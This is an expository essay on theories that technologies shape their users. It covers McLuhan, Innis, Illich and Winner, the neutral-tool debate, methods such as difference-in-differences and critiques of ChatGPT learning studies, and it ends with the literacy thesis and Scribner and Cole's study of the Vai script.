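# How technologies shape their users: the idea from McLuhan to generative AI

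## The claim and how it can be tested

For more than seventy years, historians, media theorists and philosophers have argued that technologies change the people who use them, and those people's institutions, in ways the makers never stated. In the best-known version, the Canadian theorist Marshall McLuhan held in the 1960s that the form of a medium matters more than its content. A medium is a technology through which people communicate, store or make meaning. Examples include print, television and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which let people converse with an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Content is whatever the medium carries on a given occasion, such as a particular novel or news bulletin. Critics reply that societies decide what their technologies become. The two sides have argued over writing, the printing press, television, computers and now generative AI.

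The car is a simple example of the argument. A driver can choose to drive to the shop, walk there or stay at home. Now suppose most of her neighbours buy cars too. A shopkeeper can take cheap land at the edge of town, build a car park and charge less than the shops in the centre, which lose the customers who drive and eventually close. The man next door, who never owned a car, now has to travel four miles for bread, although no driver intended that and nobody voted for it.

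The preferred use of a technology is the use it makes easiest, cheapest or most rewarding, whatever its stated purpose. A car favours trips of some length between places with parking, at speeds that make it hard to do much else along the way. Even when nobody misuses it, a car makes it harder to greet someone. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner describes a driver who sees his neighbour walking and wants to invite him to dinner. The driver slows down, honks and shouts across the street, but the neighbour can't make out the words. Someone behind starts honking, and the driver gives up and drives on.

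The closing of the shops, by contrast, is an imposed transformation, a change that follows from a technology's wide use and reaches people who did not choose it, including careful users and non-users. The social critic Ivan Illich wrote in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), "Cars create distance." Fast roads push places apart, and then people need a vehicle to get between them. Illich called the result a radical monopoly, in which one type of product, rather than one brand such as Ford, dominates a need that people used to meet for themselves. He thought cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because walking there was no longer a practical way to get about.

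Illich's Mexican example is about a farmer who doesn't drive. In the 1930s, Illich writes, slow trucks on dirt roads took the farmer and his pig to market. After 1945 the money went into highways between the big centres, and the farmer had to ride a bus without the pig or sell it to a trucker who worked for the meat merchant. He still paid taxes for the highways. Illich wrote as a polemicist, and he gives very little weight to the gains from fast roads, though he grants that they tie a region into the world market.

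### The neutral-tool view

People who call AI "just a tool" are stating the neutral-tool view, which holds that a technology is neither good nor bad and only its use matters. Frank Elavsky (2025) objects in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* that driving a car carefully does nothing to fix a city where nobody can walk. There are stronger arguments for the neutral-tool view than the "just a tool" slogan.

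Most people who hold that technology is value-neutral treat the claim as too obvious to argue for. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer, equally good for building a house and for crushing a skull. The philosopher Joseph Pitt, however, argued for the claim at length in *“Guns Don't Kill, People Kill”* (2014). He takes a value to be someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt's reasoning in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021). If artefacts held values in any sense worth debating, we should be able to find them there, but no one can point to a line on a blueprint that is a value, as they can to the heights and depths marked on it. People also disagree about whose value an object would hold. A university president, for example, sees prestige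 in a football stadium, while a player sees a step towards a professional career. Pitt concludes that talk of values in objects is either false or trivial.

Miller replies that this conclusion simply follows from the definition: if values are endorsements, then of course concrete can't contain one. He proposes instead that an object embodies a value when its function carries that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He has in mind cases like city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The last condition is hard to meet, though, because the bars also help old people stand up. Heyndels points out that Pitt says artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample would refute him. A weaker neutrality would survive it, on which objects do embody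 values but always conflicting ones that cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add up the values to show this.

The car raises a different question from whether an object can hold a value. Even if Pitt is right that a car has no politics, the shops still moved. Defenders of neutrality have a good answer, probably their best, which is that people made every decision along the way. Shopkeepers bought the land, customers followed the prices, and councils wrote the rules. *Auto oriented development is a radical monopoly* (2023), a post on the blog The Daily Parker, makes the last point, blaming land-use laws that spread destinations apart and leave the car as the only way to reach them. If so, the remedy is to change the laws, and the car itself is irrelevant.

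The answer leaves out that people who hold this view judge uses one at a time. Each trip to the edge of town was harmless by itself, and the damage came from all the trips together, which were not any one person's use. The debate over guns is similar. The American gun lobby asks who is holding the gun and for what purpose. *On Guns and other Devices* presents the opposing view that a society where guns circulate freely is different from one that controls them strictly, even for people who have never touched a gun.

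### Three strengths of the claim

"Technology shapes us" can mean at least three things, and writers often treat evidence for the weakest claim as if it supported the strongest.

The modest claim is that a technology makes some uses easier than others. *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'*, a reply to Pitt, gives the example of a gun with a two-part trigger that needs an adult's hands, which makes it harder for a child to fire. The trigger doesn't determine what anyone wants to do with the gun, but it does affect who gets shot. A researcher could refute a claim like this by changing the design and finding that behaviour stayed the same. For example, children might fire the new gun as often as the old one, or shoppers with and without cars might go to the same shops. Some designs do turn out to make no difference, but almost nobody disputes the modest claim in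 general, and Pitt doesn't need to.

A bolder claim is that a widely used technology changes people whatever they use it for and, if it is a medium, whatever its content. Winner's example is television. He grants that, in a trivial sense, people can always turn off their sets. But the surveys he cites found that Americans watch seven hours a day, and he argues that television has become the standard topic of conversation at work and at school, so a person who turns it off still lives among people who watched. Two findings would count against the bolder claim. One is that the change depends on the content, so that news makes viewers better informed, game shows make them worse informed, and no common effect remains once researchers account for what people watched. The other is that places with and without the medium change in the same direction at the same speed.

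The broadest claim, technological determinism, is that technology is a main cause of social change and follows a course that people do little to choose. A person can accept that machines cause a great deal without accepting that people have little choice over their course. Winner, whom readers sometimes take for a determinist, calls the doctrine far too sweeping because it doesn't account for the choices people really have. He prefers to say that societies sleepwalk into their technologies, which implies that they could choose them more deliberately.

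Evidence against determinism would be one technology producing different results in different social orders, or a society that lastingly refused or redirected a technology. Illich supplies some of this evidence, though perhaps against the general direction of his argument. Boats on Thailand's canals used to carry people, rice and tax collectors. He writes that car owners could never have competed with the boats if the World Bank hadn't financed roads and the government hadn't changed the law. In Mexico, trucks served villages under one road policy and bypassed them under the next. Luise Freese's *Technology does not contain its politics* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that the same capability could shorten the working week or leave a handful of companies owning what everyone else has to rent, depending on who owns and governs it. This is a forecast, so it can illustrate the position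 but can't yet support it.

Determinism can't be tested unless it specifies where and when a technology will prevail. Over a long enough period any resistance looks like delay, so a determinist can always reply that the boats lost anyway. People debating AI in 2026 still disagree about whether societies can choose. Researchers have the best chance of testing the bolder claim, that wide use of a technology changes people, but even that is difficult.

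### Separating a medium from everything that comes with it

Suppose that people who watch a lot of television read less than people who watch little. The medium or the programmes might cause the difference. Or people who already read little might be more likely to watch a lot of television.

Education researchers have argued over the first part of this problem since 1983, when Richard Clark reviewed decades of studies comparing teaching media and concluded that the medium makes no difference to learning. He likened the medium to a truck that delivers groceries without changing their nutritional value, and the teaching method to the food. The analogy still appears, for instance in University of London's *The delivery truck always rings twice* (2026). Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that media have distinct capabilities that affect learning when a teacher combines them with a suitable method.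 On either view, a researcher who changes the method and the medium together learns little about the medium.

*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the experiments in two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others), both of which had found that ChatGPT improves learning. It checked whether students with and without ChatGPT had received the same kind of instruction, the same practice with the test material and the same amount of time. Only 6 of 63 comparisons in the first meta-analysis and 3 of 46 in the second clearly met all three conditions. Typically, when a comparison failed, one group had ChatGPT to help with problems and the other had no help, so any gain might have come from having help of any kind. In seven of the 63 comparisons, the students with ChatGPT could also use it during the final test. Most of the remaining studies fell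 short because they described their lessons in too little detail to check. With the benefit of the doubt, 43 comparisons in the first meta-analysis and 29 in the second would pass. The journal retracted the second meta-analysis in April 2026 because of discrepancies.

Lawson and colleagues also wanted to check whether the two groups had seen the same content. They dropped the idea because ChatGPT's text depends on what each student types, and they could not decide what would count as a match. A researcher can at least hold the text of a printed book fixed and vary the medium, but it is hard to say what that would mean for a chat assistant.

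Differences between people who adopt a technology and people who don't can also distort comparisons. In *Television and Voter Turnout*, the economist Matthew Gentzkow (2006) warns that comparing heavy viewers with light ones, or places with many stations and places with few, risks severe bias because the groups differ in unmeasured ways. American counties differed even before television arrived. In those that got a station between 1940 and 1944, 60 per cent of people lived in urban areas, against 26 per cent in those that waited until 1952 or later. The early counties were also richer, and 73 per cent of their eligible voters had voted in 1940, against 55 per cent in the late ones. Anyone who credited television with later differences between the two groups would largely be measuring the effect of living near a big city.

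A natural experiment, in which a technology reaches some people before others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study, avoids some of these problems. The spread of television in the United States comes close to being one. The government banned new stations during the Second World War, and the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, froze new licences from September 1948 to April 1952 while it sorted out interference between signals. Rich and populous places still tended to get television first, so the timing was not random. But Gentzkow found that once he controlled for population, income and voter turnout in 1940, the other characteristics he had on record did not predict which counties had to wait until after the freeze.

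In a hypothetical example, Town A gets television in 1950 and Town B gets it in 1954, for reasons unrelated to reading. A surveyor asks people in both towns how many hours a week they read, in 1949 and again in 1953, when only Town A has television.

| | 1949 | 1953 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (television from 1950) | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Town B (no television until 1954) | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Weekly reading fell from ten hours to seven in Town A, which got television, and from eight to seven in Town B, which did not. Whatever took Town B's hour, perhaps longer shifts or a new cinema, presumably affected Town A as well, so the surveyor subtracts Town B's change from Town A's: (7 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −2. The estimate is that television cut reading by two hours a week. Comparing the towns only in 1953 would suggest that television had no effect, and looking only at Town A would attribute all three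 lost hours to it. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and the general formula in *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) is the same subtraction, using averages instead of these invented hours.

This estimate assumes that without television, reading in Town A would also have fallen by one hour. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. No one can observe whether it holds, because Town A did get television. If a factory opened there in 1951 and put half the town on night shifts, part of the two hours would be due to the factory. Researchers can check whether reading in the two towns followed similar trends before 1950. A good match makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

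The answer can also depend on the scale, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains in detail. Town B's reading fell by one hour, which was an eighth of its total. If Town A's reading would also have fallen by an eighth without television, it would have gone from 10 hours to 8.75, and the effect of television shrinks from 2 hours to 1.75. The surveyor can't tell from the figures for these two years which version of "the same trend" is right.

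The subtraction also removes anything that affected both towns at once. If national advertisers move their money to television and a magazine folds, readers in Town B lose the magazine too, years before they own a set, and the method treats that loss as background change. Changes of this kind are imposed transformations, so a natural experiment between towns will tend to miss some of the effects that Illich and Winner cared about most. The experiment also doesn't separate the medium from its content. Town A got television and the programmes of 1950 on the same day, so the two lost hours are the effect of both.

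## Innis and McLuhan, 1950 to 1988: form over content

Two professors at the University of Toronto did the most to develop the idea that a medium has effects of its own, regardless of its content. Harold Innis, an economic historian, compared ancient empires that wrote on different materials. Marshall McLuhan, who taught English and learned much from Innis, looked for patterns in poems, newspapers and anthropologists' work.

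### Stone, papyrus and empire

Innis made his name with histories of the Canadian Pacific Railway, the fur trade and the cod fisheries. He found that regions which lived by exporting a few raw materials tended to become dependent on the distant centres that bought them. Heyer's *Empire, history, and communications viewed from the margins* (1993) explains that Innis later applied this reasoning to information, looking for the same dependence between the places that distributed it and the places that received it. The six lectures he gave at Oxford in May 1948, in a series on imperial economic history, became *Empire and Communications* (1950). According to Buxton's *Reading Empire and Communications*, Innis covered some five thousand years and expressly declined to make the British Empire his subject.

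Innis (1949), in *The Bias of Communication*, the essay that gave his 1951 collection its title, sorts media by whether they carry knowledge better through time or across space. He called this tendency a medium's bias. Stone and clay are hard to move but last for centuries, so a society that writes on them can keep a law or a prayer unchanged. This suits priests and anyone else whose authority rests on continuity. Papyrus and paper are light, so a ruler can use them to send orders to a distant province and get reports back, which suits officials. Innis thought that to last, an empire had to solve the problems of both time and space, and that most solved only one.

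Innis took his other main idea, the monopoly of knowledge, from economics. If only a few people can read the script or get hold of the writing material, they control the records, the law and the calendar. As with any monopoly, the people shut out have a reason to look for a substitute, and Innis expected them to find it at the edges, where the monopolists were weakest. His example is the alphabet. Egyptian and Babylonian scribes had spent centuries mastering hundreds of signs. Semitic peoples on the fringes of the two civilisations borrowed the simplest Egyptian signs and dropped the rest.

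Egyptian farmers depended on a yearly flood, so whoever could predict it had power, and Innis thinks a reliable calendar helped one king gain control of the whole country. The king then needed his authority to outlive him, so mummies, pyramids and texts carved in tombs presented him as an immortal god. By the age of the pyramids, which Innis dates to about 2850 BC, private property had disappeared and all arable land belonged to the king.

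Then papyrus began to compete with stone. Scribes, who wrote on it with a brush in a quicker script, became a profession. Royal authority declined after about 2540 BC. The king sank from Great God to son of the sun god Ra, while Ra's priests gained power. After about 2000 BC ordinary Egyptians won religious rights, including a claim to immortality. Innis argues that these changes strained Egypt so badly that foreign invaders, the Hyksos, could hold it from 1660 to 1580 BC. The Egyptians drove them out with horses and light chariots and went on to conquer an empire. A later king tried to unite its peoples in the worship of the solar disc, but the priests defeated him. In Innis's view, the priests' monopoly, protected by a difficult script, blocked further change until the Assyrians and then the Persians took over.

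Papyrus is one link in this chain, and the flood, the calendar and the chariots also explain much of the change. The story fits Innis's own rule badly, since the heavy medium, stone, served a king and the light one, papyrus, gave power to priests. Later evidence also weakens his chronology. In 2013 a team under the French Egyptologist Pierre Tallet found papyri from the reign of Khufu at Wadi al-Jarf, on the Red Sea coast. They include the logbook of a crew that shipped limestone for the Great Pyramid, so Khufu's officials were already keeping accounts on papyrus while his workers built it. Innis could answer that papyrus mattered only once it was widely used, which came later, but then the date of its arrival explains very little.

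Rome is a clearer case because Innis can explain how the writing material affected which texts survived. Roman officials ran a vast territory on Egyptian papyrus, which was fragile, and Innis thinks they never found a secure way to make their authority last. Christians preferred the codex, a book with pages, and made it from parchment, which is animal skin. Parchment lasted, and any farming region could produce it, so when the spread of Islam cut off papyrus exports, small monasteries across Europe could keep making books. Old texts survived only if somebody copied them from papyrus rolls into parchment books. The copyists were mostly churchmen, who copied Christian works and neglected pagan ones, so most of ancient literature could vanish without anyone deliberately destroying it.

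### What the critics made of Innis

The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe, whose books Innis had relied on, reviewed *Empire and Communications* in 1951. He praised the approach but pointed out several inaccuracies, which he kindly attributed to Innis's distance from first-hand sources. Buxton confirms that Innis could not read the ancient scripts and worked from other scholars' books, often stringing together short extracts.

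In a reply to Childe called *Communications and Archaeology*, Innis (1951) admitted that depending on limited printed sources had biased him, and said that archaeologists were biased too, because they study whatever is hard enough to survive in the ground. He also denied that monopolies of knowledge need a difficult script, writing that cheap paper and printing had given North America "a monopoly of superficiality". This stretches the concept a long way, because a monopoly in Egypt meant that few people could read the records, while in North America it seems to mean that nearly everyone reads the same bad newspapers.

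Childe's work contains a better argument against Innis than his review did. Heyer reports that Childe saw writing as a hallmark of civilisation, but thought it had little effect without other conditions. Merchants and craftsmen in Mycenaean Greece could write, but their economy and settlements were too small for writing to transform them as it had Egypt. If Childe is right, writing made that transformation possible, but the transformation also depended on the scale of the society.

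Marvin (1986), in *Innis, McLuhan and Marx*, argues that the same medium binds space in some of Innis's histories and time in others, and that he never explains why a medium can't do both. His 1949 essay supports her. In it, the Egyptians use stone to preserve the pharaoh for eternity, while King Hammurabi of Babylon uses it for laws meant to impose uniformity across an empire. Parchment is supposed to favour time, yet Innis notes that its durability let monks carry books over long distances, away from danger. Clay was also easier to transport than he supposed, since the kings of Babylon and Assyria sent clay letters to the Egyptian court in the fourteenth century BC. Marvin adds that any medium's reach depends on the roads and ships available, which Innis hardly discusses in this connection. If stone can serve priests in one country and lawgivers in another, a historian has to look at the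 politics to know what effect it will have.

Some readers think this criticism treats Innis as more of a determinist than he was. De Norcia, in *Of Stone, Books, and Freedom*, argues that Innis saw technologies as one set of forces among many, and that the Egyptians in his account deliberately played one medium off against another. This is a fair reading of Innis's essay, which also gives a large role to rivers, wars and religious quarrels. But it makes the theory much weaker, because if a medium's effect depends on those other forces, knowing that an empire wrote on papyrus is not enough to predict much about it. The theory remains useful as a set of questions about who can produce a medium, who can read it, how far it travels and how long it lasts.

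### The medium is the message

In *Space, Time, and Communications*, the American communications scholar James Carey described the most interesting North American work on the subject as an arc from Innis to McLuhan. He borrowed Oscar Wilde's joke about Niagara Falls, saying the arc would be more impressive if it ran the other way. Innis wrote about institutions and who controlled them, while McLuhan wrote mainly about the mind and the senses and mostly left out Innis's monopolists. In an essay for a later edition of Innis's *The Bias of Communication* (1951), Innis's biographer Alexander John Watson examines how McLuhan took the politics out of Innis's work.

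In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan uses "medium" to mean anything that extends a human body or sense, including clothes, money, railways and electric light. In his phrase "the medium is the message", the "message" is the change of scale, pace or pattern that a medium brings into human affairs. Movement, roads and wheels existed before railways, but railways made travel faster and larger in scale, which created new types of city, work and leisure. McLuhan says these changes happened in the tropics and in the north alike, whatever freight the trains carried.

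McLuhan's purest case is the electric light, because it seems to have no content. People use it for brain surgery and for night baseball, and McLuhan says it doesn't matter which. Both can now continue after dusk. A city with electric light has a night shift, evening classes and late shops, which affect even people who go to bed at nine. In the terms used for the car, these are imposed transformations. But McLuhan goes too quickly from "the light makes this possible" to "the uses don't matter". A factory owner can fill the new hours with a second shift, and a parliament can forbid it, so nights could be very different in two towns with the same lamps.

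McLuhan thought content distracts people from the effects of the medium itself. He says the content of any medium is another medium: speech is the content of writing, writing is the content of print, and a novel or a play is the content of a film. Viewers argue about the plot and overlook what cinema is doing to them. He compares content to the "juicy piece of meat" that a burglar brings for the watchdog. He was arguing against David Sarnoff, the head of the broadcasting company RCA, who had stated the neutral-tool view by saying that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their use determines their value. McLuhan replied that one could say the same of the smallpox virus. The comparison is funny but weak, since smallpox has hardly any good uses and radio has many. His more serious complaint was that Sarnoff thought a technology could only add to what people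 already are.

McLuhan thought people fail to notice these changes because of how technology affects the body. He held that every technology extends some organ or sense, and that electric media extend the central nervous system itself. He expected the last extension to be a technological simulation of consciousness. In Playboy's *Marshall McLuhan Interview* (1969), he says that whenever people extend a part of themselves, the nervous system seems to protect itself by numbing that part. He called this "Narcissus narcosis", after the youth in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection. He believed people become as unaware of a new technology as a fish is of water, and notice an environment fully only when another has replaced it. McLuhan offers no physiological evidence for the numbing, though his simpler observation that people stop noticing what is always there doesn't depend on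 such evidence.

McLuhan also believed that each new extension upsets the balance among the senses. In his account, people without writing used all their senses in harmony, with hearing dominant. The phonetic alphabet then made sight dominant, and print carried this further. He thought electric media, starting with the telegraph, were restoring the old balance and making people tribal again. He also thought television would alter how people perceive even if they disagreed with everything on it. McLuhan doesn't say how to measure the ratio between hearing and sight, which makes these claims hard to test. Part of his evidence came from J. C. Carothers, a colonial psychiatrist who had likened Africans to Europeans after a lobotomy. McLuhan used Carothers's account of literacy's effects on "tribal man" as if it were a neutral report from the field.

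McLuhan also divides media into hot and cool. A hot medium extends one sense in high definition, meaning that it is full of data, and leaves the audience little to fill in. A cool medium gives little data, so the audience has to take part. Photographs, radio, film, print and lectures are hot, while cartoons, the telephone, television, speech and seminars are cool. McLuhan says a hot medium breaks up tribal societies, and he gives an example from Australia. Among one Aboriginal people, stone axes were scarce and a mark of male status. Missionaries handed out steel axes freely, including to women and children. Men then had to borrow axes from women, and the old hierarchy collapsed.

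This is the strongest example in the early chapters, but the axe's "heat" doesn't explain it. Nobody misused the steel axes, which did everything stone ones did, only better. The men lost their standing because of who owned the axes and how many there were. The story supports the idea that a useful tool can overturn a society that never chose the change, but not that the tool's form alone does it. If the missionaries had traded a few axes to the older men, the hierarchy might have come out stronger.

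### Four questions about a car

McLuhan died in 1980, leaving a project that his son Eric finished and published in 1988 as *Laws of Media*. The book reduces the theory to four questions about any human artefact. What does it enhance? What does it make obsolete? What does it retrieve that something earlier had made obsolete? And what does it turn into when people push it to an extreme?

The car enhances the speed and privacy of travel and makes the horse-drawn carriage obsolete, along with a good deal of walking. Less obviously, it brings back the freedom a rider on horseback had to leave when he liked and go his own way. Railway travellers had shared a carriage and followed somebody else's route and timetable.

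The fourth answer is the traffic jam. The number of cars that pass along a lane in an hour is the number on each kilometre multiplied by their speed. Twenty cars per kilometre at 100 kilometres an hour makes 2,000 cars an hour, but a hundred cars per kilometre at 10 kilometres an hour makes only 1,000. The car, which lets people go where they like, now keeps them stuck in traffic, even though no single driver has done anything unusual. Illich's point that cars create distance describes a similar reversal.

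Eric McLuhan recalled that his father wanted the new book to be scientific, and had taken from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that a scientific statement is one that somebody could disprove. The McLuhans claimed that their four questions fit every artefact, and invited readers to find an exception. But the claim is hard to disprove, because each question always has some answer. One could equally say that the car retrieves the private coach or the nomad's tent, and the method gives no way to rule out either answer. The fourth question is the most useful because an engineer can test an answer by counting cars. Even then, people had to study roads to learn how much traffic is too much and whether to expect the jam or the distant suburb, because the method doesn't predict either.

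### Channel, code and message

Umberto Eco, the Italian theorist of signs who later became famous as a novelist, made a precise objection to McLuhan in a 1967 lecture in New York, *Towards a Semiological Guerrilla Warfare*. He said McLuhan used "medium" for three different things, the channel, the code and the message. The channel is the physical means that carries a signal, such as a telephone wire. The code is the set of rules that gives signals a meaning, such as an alphabet or a language. The message is what someone says on a particular occasion using both.

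Eco distinguished three roles for light, McLuhan's favourite example. A lamp that flashes Morse code is a source of signals. If two lovers have agreed that a lit window means "come up", the lamp is the message. If somebody switches it on to read a book, the light is a channel. Light affects people differently in each case, so we learn nothing from the statement that light is a medium whose message is itself until we know which role it is playing.

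Eco imagined a television advertisement for a refrigerator. A bank clerk in Milan sees it as a reason to go shopping. An unemployed peasant in Calabria, in the poor south, sees a prosperous world that has no place for him and that he may have to fight for. Both men receive the same images through the same channel, but they interpret them using different codes. Eco concluded that anyone who wants to change television's effects should work with broadcasters and also get viewers to discuss what they have seen.

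This objection doesn't affect McLuhan's claims about railways, because a train can change the size of a city without passengers having to interpret it. It does weaken his claims about television. He assumes that content matters as little in films and broadcasts, where there is a great deal to interpret, as it does in railways and lamps, where there is little. A defender can still say that the clerk and the peasant now both spend the evening at home in front of a set, and that this shared habit may change Italy more than any advertisement. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require counting how many evenings people spend this way.

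### Could anything refute him?

Whether a medium is hot or cool is hard to measure because McLuhan's definition combines the amount of data in the medium with the audience's effort, and the two can vary independently. Somebody can study a dense photograph for an hour and glance at a cartoon for a second. He also calls speech cool and radio hot, although much of what radio carries is speech. He classed television as cool in 1964 partly because its picture was poor. A modern high-definition set should be hot by the same definition, so the effects he attributed to television should have begun to reverse when people replaced their old sets. McLuhan gave no scale for deciding when a medium changes from cool to hot.

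McLuhan's claims were also hard to test. In a study of children and television, the communications researcher Wilbur Schramm found places that television hadn't reached and ran tests there. McLuhan praised the idea but dismissed the results. Schramm had measured programme preferences, hours of viewing and vocabulary, all of which McLuhan considered matters of content, and so "he had nothing to report". The complaint has some force, since a vocabulary test might well miss a change in how children pay attention. But McLuhan did not name a test that would detect such a change when he dismissed the study, and without one, any study that finds no effect can be said to have measured the wrong thing.

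McLuhan explains away counterexamples in his history in the same way. He credits print with making the French uniform enough for a revolution. England also had print but no French-style revolution, which he attributes to the strength of its oral common law. That may be right, but it would mean that a medium's effect depends on the institutions it meets, which he had denied in the case of the railway.

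McLuhan answered complaints like these by saying that he had never offered a theory. He told Playboy that his books were a process of discovery and that he used facts as "tentative probes". He compared himself to a safe-cracker who listens and tries combinations until the door opens. He said he had no fixed point of view and was ready to junk any statement that events didn't bear out. He wanted to train people's perception, as artists do, so that they would notice a new environment while they could still do something about it. He also said that people who understood the changes could anticipate and control them, which a strict determinist would deny.

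Some of McLuhan's probes can now be checked against events. General Motors paid him to tell its executives that cars were a thing of the past, and he told a packaging company that packages would soon be obsolete. Neither has become obsolete in the ordinary sense. But McLuhan was fond of the saying "If it works, it's obsolete", and in that sense cars and packages were already obsolete when he made the predictions.

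The defence works for the car and the four questions, where a loose suggestion leads to something an engineer can check. It works less well for *Understanding Media*, which doesn't read like a list of suggestions. McLuhan wrote there that the uses of a medium are "as diverse as they are ineffectual in shaping the form of human association". This is a claim about the world, and the steel axes, his own example, are evidence against it.

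## Writing and print: what literacy and the press changed

The worry that a medium changes its users for the worse is much older than Innis and McLuhan. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 360 BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who has invented writing and presents it to King Thamus. Theuth promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. He calls it a *pharmakon*, a word that can mean a medicine or a poison (*Phaedrus Part IV*, 2014).

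Thamus answers that an inventor is a poor judge of whether his invention will help or harm its users, because he is too fond of it. He predicts that people who learn to write will stop exercising their memories and rely on marks outside themselves. He calls writing a recipe "not for memory, but for reminder". Pupils will read a great deal without a teacher, he says, so they will seem to know much while knowing very little, and other people will find them a burden. Socrates also objects that someone who questions a written text only gets the same words back.

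Thamus could be right that writing weakens memory and still be wrong to reject it. A merchant who writes down his customers' debts may remember fewer of them unaided, but he will probably collect more. Theuth judges the merchant by what he can do with his list, and Thamus by what he can do without it. People who argue about whether AI erodes skill often differ in the same way.

### The literacy thesis

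In *Preface to Plato* (1963), the classicist Eric Havelock tried to explain why Plato wanted to ban poets from his ideal city. Havelock argued that before the Greeks could write, they stored their laws and customs in epic verse, because people remember rhythm, stock phrases and exciting stories. Listeners learned by getting swept up in the performance, which left them little chance to ask whether Achilles was right. Readers no longer had to spend their effort on remembering, so they could stop, go back, and ask what justice is in general.

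Havelock credited the alphabet in particular. It has signs for vowels as well as consonants, so a reader can work out an unfamiliar sentence. He thought older scripts left so much to guesswork that people used them mainly for texts they already half knew. In a sympathetic essay, *The Coming Classics Revolution*, Wells (2016) writes that Havelock believed no other kind of writing had ever let people produce new ideas and spread them widely, but concedes that most scholars still dismiss or ignore this claim.

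*The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963) gave the thesis its most influential form. One of its examples comes from the Gonja people of Ghana, where Jack Goody had worked as an anthropologist. Around 1900, British officials recorded a story that the founder of the Gonja state had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its seven divisions. Two of the divisions then disappeared. When researchers collected the story again sixty years later, the founder had five sons. The story could have changed without anyone lying, because people had stopped telling the part that no longer explained anything and had no written record to check it against.

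A written record makes contradictions visible. In the passage reprinted as *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody says that writing gives speech a semi-permanent form, so people can scrutinise it in a new way. A reader can compare two accounts, notice that they disagree and begin to doubt one of them, or check whether a speaker's last statement follows from the others. According to the psychologist David Olson, the results that Goody and Watt claimed included formal logic and a sharp line between myth and history. The alphabet matters here because doubters need others to share their doubts, and an alphabet lets more people read. In the reprint of their essay in *Literacy in Traditional Societies* (1968), Goody and Watt note that a reader of Chinese must learn at least 3,000 characters to be reasonably literate, which kept the number of readers small.

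Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and former student of McLuhan, applied the thesis to the individual mind, most fully in *Orality and Literacy* (1982). In *Writing Restructures Thought*, he uses the word "nevertheless" as an example. By the time a speaker reaches "the-less", the "never" has gone, so a spoken word is an event. Literate people picture the whole word at once and come to treat it as a thing they can take out of a conversation, define and compare with other words.

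Ong relied heavily on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria carried out in Uzbekistan in the early 1930s. Luria showed people a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which did not belong. Peasants who could not read tended to insist that all four belonged together, since the tools were useless without the wood. People with a little education picked out the log. But they had also sat in classrooms and worked on collective farms, where they had got used to strangers asking questions with no practical point, so the interviews can't show whether reading made the difference.

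Historical evidence also raised doubts. Chinese thinkers of the third century BC wrote about valid argument without an alphabet. The anthropologist Kathleen Gough, writing in the same 1968 volume, compared China and India and concluded that literacy made some developments possible but was not enough to cause them. Goody himself denied that writing alone caused such changes. But nobody had tested people who could read but had never been to school.

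### Reading without school: the Vai

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found such readers among the Vai, a largely Muslim people on the north-west coast of Liberia, where they worked from 1973 to 1978. They designed the study with Luria's expedition in mind (Spinuzzi, 2018, *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*). Their main report, *The Psychology of Literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1981), draws on tests of more than a thousand people.

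The Vai used three scripts. Children learned English in school and Arabic in Qur'anic classes, where they mostly memorised and recited. The Vai had invented the third script about 150 years earlier. It has a sign for each syllable, and people passed it on privately, without schools or professional teachers. Between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men could read it, and about half of these readers had never been to school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare unschooled readers with neighbours who couldn't read, and both with people who had been to school.

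In *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), Scribner and Cole describe how they changed their tests as the results came in. They first gave more than 700 adults the kinds of task that earlier psychologists had used to support the literacy thesis. In a sorting task, for instance, participants grouped objects by colour, shape or use, and the tester noted whether they could switch to another basis and explain their choices. People with more schooling did better, but men who could read only the Vai script did no better than men who couldn't read at all.

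Scribner and Cole then tested a narrower idea, that learning to read teaches people to think about language itself. They asked people to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, define words, reason from a syllogism and distinguish a thing from its name. Readers of the Vai script did slightly better on a few of these tasks, including the one on grammar. But people who did well on one task were hardly more likely to do well on another, so the results gave no evidence of a general skill.

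After a year the researchers stopped bringing in laboratory tests and watched what people did with the script. The Vai mostly wrote letters, between one and forty a month, which often arrived by taxi. They also listed who had given what at funerals, because families have to return the gifts, and some farmers and craftsmen kept accounts.

A letter-writer has to explain things to somebody who isn't there. So the researchers taught people a board game in which two players race counters across eight coloured stripes. They asked each person to explain it to someone who didn't know it, once face to face without the board and once in a dictated letter. Men who could read the Vai script gave far more information both times. They almost always started by saying what sort of thing they were describing, such as a race between two people that one of them wins. Vai letters start in much the same way,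 with a statement of their purpose.

Scribner and Cole based another test on the difficulty of reading Vai. The script leaves out tone, which changes the meaning of a word, and writers don't put spaces between words, so a reader says a string of syllables aloud in different ways until it makes sense. Scribner and Cole played recordings of slow sentences, with breaks either between words or between syllables, and asked people to repeat them. Readers had no advantage when the breaks came between words, but when they came between syllables, experienced readers did better than everyone else, including men who had been reading for fewer years.

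The 1981 book reports that people who had studied the Qur'an in Arabic did better at learning a list of words that grew by one word at a time, which is close to how they had learned their verses. Thamus might not have expected this, because they were using a written text to practise memory.

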